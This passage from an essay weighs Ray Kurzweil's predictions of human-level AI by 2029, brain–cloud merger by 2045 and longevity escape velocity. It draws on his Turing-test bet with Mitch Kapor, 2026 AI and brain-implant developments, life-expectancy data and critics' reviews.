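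Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke fits forecasters who keep pushing back their dates, but Kurzweil has kept to 2029, which was 30 years away in 1999 and is now three. When Quiggin posted the review again on 29 November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he focused on whether demand for computing grows faster than its price falls. If it does, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and economic growth speeds up. If it doesn't, AI may transform coding and mathematics but change most other work little, and the companies building data centres will lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says that no one can tell. That outcome would hurt Kurzweil's forecast more than a slowdown in chips would, because so much of the recent growth in computing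 has come from spending.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that good questioning would expose a machine that had no body and had not lived a human life.

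*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. The two men and a third person they agree on choose three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then say whether each candidate is human or machine, and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two foils. Judges and foils may not use machine intelligence.

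The ranking is harsher than it looks. Even if the judges could not tell the four candidates apart, the computer would fail some trials by chance, because some candidate has to rank near the bottom. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If it did well in two trials and badly in the third, the committee would have to argue over whether it had passed the session.

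Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a much easier version of the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert who used slang, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, it was picked 36 per cent of the time. Participants picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

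That result would not win the bet. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate instead of five minutes, and the committee could choose people who know how language models go wrong. A persona that convinces people during brief small talk may fail under that questioning. The bet is easier in one respect, because a judge may decide that all four candidates are human, whereas Jones and Bergen's participants had to choose between two. A model that seems more human than real people would also rank very high.

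Kurzweil has been cautious about claiming victory. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil posted a transcript of his chat with the bot, found its performance lacking and predicted a long run of dubious claims. The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In autumn 2025, 525 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

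### What AI could do by late 2026

By one reasonable reading, a machine had already produced in 1996 the kind of theorem that Metz was still waiting for in 2024. That October, EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after a search of about eight days. The mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and nobody had found the answer. The New York Times reported the proof that December.

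Metz could reply that Robbins discovered the theorem and EQP only proved it. But that defence would also exclude the most famous result of 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician produced the proof with the company's model Claude. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation. People had posed both problems. If proving someone else's conjecture counts, Metz's line was 28 years out of date when he wrote it.

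These proofs are stronger evidence for Kurzweil's forecast than any test of conversation, because the work is among the hardest that people do. But VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. Kurzweil's definition covers anything a human can do, including choosing what to work on, so the proofs fall short of it.

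METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, which suits AI because a program can check the answers, and succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs. But this rate of doubling is more than four times as fast as the line on Kurzweil's chart. If it lasted until 2029, few of these caveats would matter much for office work.

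Geoffrey Hinton, who once dismissed Kurzweil's date, has changed his mind more than most. He told Metz that things were happening "much faster than I expected". In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Superintelligence is a higher bar than the human-level AI Kurzweil predicted for 2029. But Hinton was impressed by how well neural networks turned out to work, so his change of mind is little evidence for or against the computing chart.

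Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Kurzweil says that when experts met at Stanford to discuss his 1999 prediction, their average estimate was that it would take a hundred years. His book cites a 2018 survey that pointed to about 2060, and by May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus matched his date of 2029. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027.

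The forecast's prospects now depend mostly on what counts as human-level AI. The Turing-test version looks likely to come true, perhaps early. The broader version is much less certain, as Lee (2026) shows in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* by comparing two forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. The State of AI Report predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs, and its median date is 2050. In September 2026, Kurzweil was still giving a date of about 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

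## Merging with AI by 2045 and living to see it

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. He expects superhuman AI to help engineer the link between brains and computers, so the second date depends partly on the first. It also depends on progress in electrodes and surgery, which the computing chart does not track. Kurzweil would have to live to 97 to see the Singularity.

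### How the merger would work

The link would extend the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most higher thought. Kurzweil thinks of it as a hierarchy of small repeating modules, with the higher levels handling more abstract ideas, according to the Cato Institute's review of the 2024 book. Kurzweil writes that during the 2030s people will connect the upper levels to the cloud, where computers will simulate further layers of neurons. He expects these layers to allow thoughts more abstract than anyone can have now. The simulated layers would also be faster than biological ones, since he puts neurons at several hundred cycles per second and digital hardware at several billion. He expects the artificial part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link works, and people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

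Today a surgeon has to open the skull to install electrodes. Kurzweil wants to use nanobots instead, though nobody has built one yet. In an interview quoted by PC Gamer, he describes them as robots the size of molecules that reach the brain through the capillaries. Sam Kean, who reviewed the book in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, writes that billions of them would enter the bloodstream, travel to the brain and implant electrodes there. Kurzweil calls this noninvasive, and Kean concludes that he and Kurzweil define the word very differently. In an interview with Martin Ford, which appears in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil says the robots would also back up the immune system and produce virtual reality from inside the nervous system.

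Kurzweil has an answer to Metz's doubts about "how exactly" consciousness would merge with a machine. He thinks subjective experience comes from the way a brain arranges information, so the material shouldn't matter. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he compares this to a JPEG file, which looks the same on a floppy disk and a USB drive. He also borrows panprotopsychism from the philosopher David Chalmers, taking it to mean that consciousness is a basic force of the universe and that complex information processing awakens it. On this view, extra layers in the cloud would deepen a person's consciousness. He told Science Friday that people could shift their awareness to take in what happens in the cloud, and that it would "feel the same".

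The JPEG comparison works only if both devices can read the file. Kean doubts that brains and AI systems share a format, citing Kurzweil's own book. When IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, viewers could see its second and third guesses, which were often absurd, and Kurzweil concludes that its thinking was "quite alien to our own". Kean asks whether connecting a brain to such a system would produce anything but a jumble. Engineers could design the artificial layers to work more like a neocortex. But Kurzweil, discussing copies of whole brains, writes that finding out what level of emulation is sufficient will be a major research project of the next two decades, which would last until about 2044. An extension that has to think along with a living brain raises much the same problem.

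So Metz was right about the "how exactly", although he could have told readers that Kurzweil has the outline of an answer. Extending a brain is less puzzling than copying one, because the original person is still there. Kurzweil suggests that "our subjective consciousness may somehow encompass all copies" of the information that defines a person, but this suggestion doesn't explain how that would happen.

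### The 2045 calculation

In 2005, Kurzweil tied the Singularity to the point when the world would add computing power equal to a billion times humanity's combined brainpower each year. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At his figure of 10¹⁶ for one brain, that equals ten billion brains, or roughly everybody alive. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times that capacity each year. According to the essay, he never explained why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

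His newer data lead to a much smaller number. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. At one doubling every sixteen months, there is time for 16.5 doublings by 2045:

1.35 × 10¹⁴ × 2^16.5 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁹

That is about eight million times less than he expected in 2005. At the same pace, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2076, when Kurzweil would be 128. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁹ as the most anyone can hope for and 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely. That would require the doubling time to lengthen to between three and a half and seven and a half years, which seems too pessimistic for AI hardware but isn't absurd.

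The 2024 book keeps the date but, according to the essay, gives no new figure for what $1,000 will buy. It instead predicts a millions-fold expansion of the mind. That is a much easier target, but its cost depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a millionfold expansion takes 10²², and the hardware would cost about $800,000 per person in 2045. If a brain performs a trillion, Kurzweil's other figure, the hardware would cost $80. People could share or rent the machines, so even the higher cost doesn't rule the forecast out.

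Computing power is probably the easier half of the problem, since anyone with a phone can already reach a data centre. The merger depends mostly on the connection between the brain and the computer. Kurzweil complained on Science Friday that phones are slow, and that people would rather have thoughts simply appear than wait to type things in.

### What implants can do in 2026

Today's brain implants help people with paralysis and lost speech. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh as the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which lets him move a cursor by thinking. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). The implant is still experimental, but in November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration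 had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results a company can use to seek approval.

A rival company, Paradromics (2026), announced in September that the first person with its Connexus implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time. In earlier tasks she had copied words that researchers chose, but now she answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. In October, Paradromics got permission to recruit people nationwide instead of only those living within four hours' drive of a study site.

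This is remarkable for the people involved, but it is far from what Kurzweil describes. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that he needs an interface with a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Reaching ten million by 2045 would take about 13 doublings, or one every 19 months. Chip makers have kept up a similar pace for decades, but electrodes, unlike transistors, have to fit into living tissue. Cursor control and speech also mostly require a device to read brain signals. To make a thought appear, it would have to write signals too, at a level of detail that nobody has approached.

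Neuralink's current design pushes threads into the cortex, and every thread displaces some tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains. In the patented design, technicians would instead place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and these would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the new neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. This might allow many more connections than wires do, and it needs no nanobots, but a patent doesn't show that it works in people.

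Safety concerns could delay the plan longer than engineering problems. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that the evidence comes from small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, with incomplete long-term follow-up, and declines to call any type of implant generally safe. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person who wants quicker access to the cloud has much less reason to.

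Kurzweil also wrote in the 2024 book that simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life "much like smartphones do today" during the coming decade, so people can check this forecast by about 2034. One of the leading implant companies had a few dozen users in late 2026, which makes the forecast look very unlikely unless he counts headsets and other devices worn outside the skull.

### Longevity escape velocity

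Kurzweil will need unusual luck or better medicine to reach 2045. He calls his plan for getting there a series of bridges. The first is what people can do now. For Kurzweil, that includes taking 80 supplements a day, according to Nathaniel Rich's New York Times review, which Picciano reposted in *New Book*. The second bridge is biotechnology, and the third is nanobots. Along the way, he expects to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

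Kurzweil said on Science Friday that scientific progress currently gives people back about four months of life for every year they live, a net loss of eight months. Because progress is exponential, he said, people will get back the full twelve months at some point between 2029 and 2035. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that the book gives the date as 2030 and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

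Kurzweil has been wrong about this date before. Luu quotes a 2001 essay in which he predicted that "within ten years" medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) gives his latest estimate.

| When Kurzweil gave the date | Escape velocity expected | Years ahead | His age by then |
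|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 | 63 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 | 81 |
| June 2024 | 2029 to 2035 | 5 to 11 | 81 to 87 |
| July 2026 | About 2032 | 6 | 84 |

Luu complained that the date was moving back by more than a year per year. This was true up to 2016, but the date has moved only about three years in the decade since. If it doesn't move again, it will arrive in six years.

A worse problem is that Kurzweil's own estimate of the current rate has fallen. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year every year", and in 2024 he said four months. If he meant the same thing both times, progress slowed by about a third over 23 years in which he had expected it to more than double. The 2001 figure was also too high. Luu estimates that the gain was then 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 worldwide and only 0.1 among the Americans who already lived longest. The worldwide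 figure was high mainly because poorer populations were catching up by preventing early deaths, which doesn't help anyone live past 100.

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which Nature Aging published three months after the profile. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They thought it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would survive to 100. But they allowed for an exception if someone finds a way to slow ageing itself, which is what Kurzweil forecasts. Their data are strong evidence against his trend line but weaker evidence against a breakthrough, which wouldn't show up in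 death rates beforehand.

Kurzweil expects the breakthrough to come from AI, which can search millions of possible drugs and simulate their effects. His favourite example is Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says took two days to design, but testing it took most of 2020. Kean objects to the whole programme because a drug that looks good on a computer still has to be tested in living bodies. Testing would be slower for a drug against ageing, because it takes years to see whether people live longer. Gefen found that most current work is still in cells, animals or early human studies, and often targets a single disease rather than ageing, so six years is a short time to reach escape velocity.

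People could still die of ageing after medicine reaches escape velocity, contrary to Kurzweil's claim to Metz that "we won't die because of ageing" by the early 2030s. Suppose he is alive in 2032 with ten years of life expectancy left, which is generous at 84, and medicine then adds exactly one year per year. His life expectancy would stay at ten years, which implies roughly a one in ten risk of dying each year and only about a one in four chance of surviving the 13 years to 2045. For him to "probably" get there, as he put it in the profile, medicine would have to go well past escape velocity soon after reaching it.

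According to the NZ Herald text of the profile, Kurzweil explained escape velocity to his aunt, a psychotherapist, when she was 98. She asked him, "Can you please hurry up with that?" and died two weeks later.

Metz also recalls that in 2013 a Times reporter asked Kurzweil whether he was predicting his own immortality. Kurzweil replied that he could never phone from the future to say he had done it, "because it's never forever". Nobody can confirm a forecast of immortality, but escape velocity would show up in old people's death rates within a few years.

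### The Maes–Garreau law

Critics often suspect futurists of expecting technology to save them just before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, formulated this suspicion as the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, naming it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Predictions in their data often differed by fifty years, so an eleven-year window would include about that share by chance.

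Kurzweil fits the law better than most. In 1999, a 51-year-old American man could expect to live until roughly 2026, and Kurzweil chose 2029 for human-level AI. But 2045 is far too late to fit, unless medicine reaches escape velocity in time to extend his life. Neither date fits the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala did find, a preference for dates 15 to 25 years away, because his were 30 and 40 years away when he chose them.

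Their test covers dates for AI but not for the end of ageing, where the suspicion is more natural. Kurzweil could reasonably hope to live to every date he has given for escape velocity. That may be wishful thinking, but someone who expected escape velocity in 2032 for good reasons would give the same date. The missed date of 2011 and the slowdown in life expectancy gains are better reasons for doubt than his motives.

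### Whether people should want it

Most reviewers of the 2024 book found it stirring but didn't believe its schedule. Kean thought many of the predictions could come true someday, but that Kurzweil's insistence that they were close spoiled "an otherwise sharp and provocative book". Nautilus complained that Kurzweil treats progress as a straight line when its history is full of dead ends. The New Republic gave him credit for his forecasts about computing power and suspected that even his bitterest critics would secretly like to test his offer of a longer life. Rich, the most hostile, saw "a panicky fear of death" in the book and objected more to its view of people as outdated hardware than to any of its dates.

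Other objections would remain even if Kurzweil turned out to be right. Geoffrey Hinton, who had come round to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, told Metz that a world run by "200-year-old white men would be an appalling place". The New Republic argues that the rich people and governments who pay for these technologies may use them to entrench their own power, and that the book shows little concern about this. The Cato Institute review, which is much friendlier to Kurzweil, raises the same concern about governments.

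Kurzweil answers that technology gets cheaper and spreads, as smartphones did. This is a good answer to the fear that only the rich would live to 200, but it doesn't answer Hinton's objection. Cheap treatment would keep the people in charge alive too, and much of the turnover in the limited number of top positions now comes from old age.
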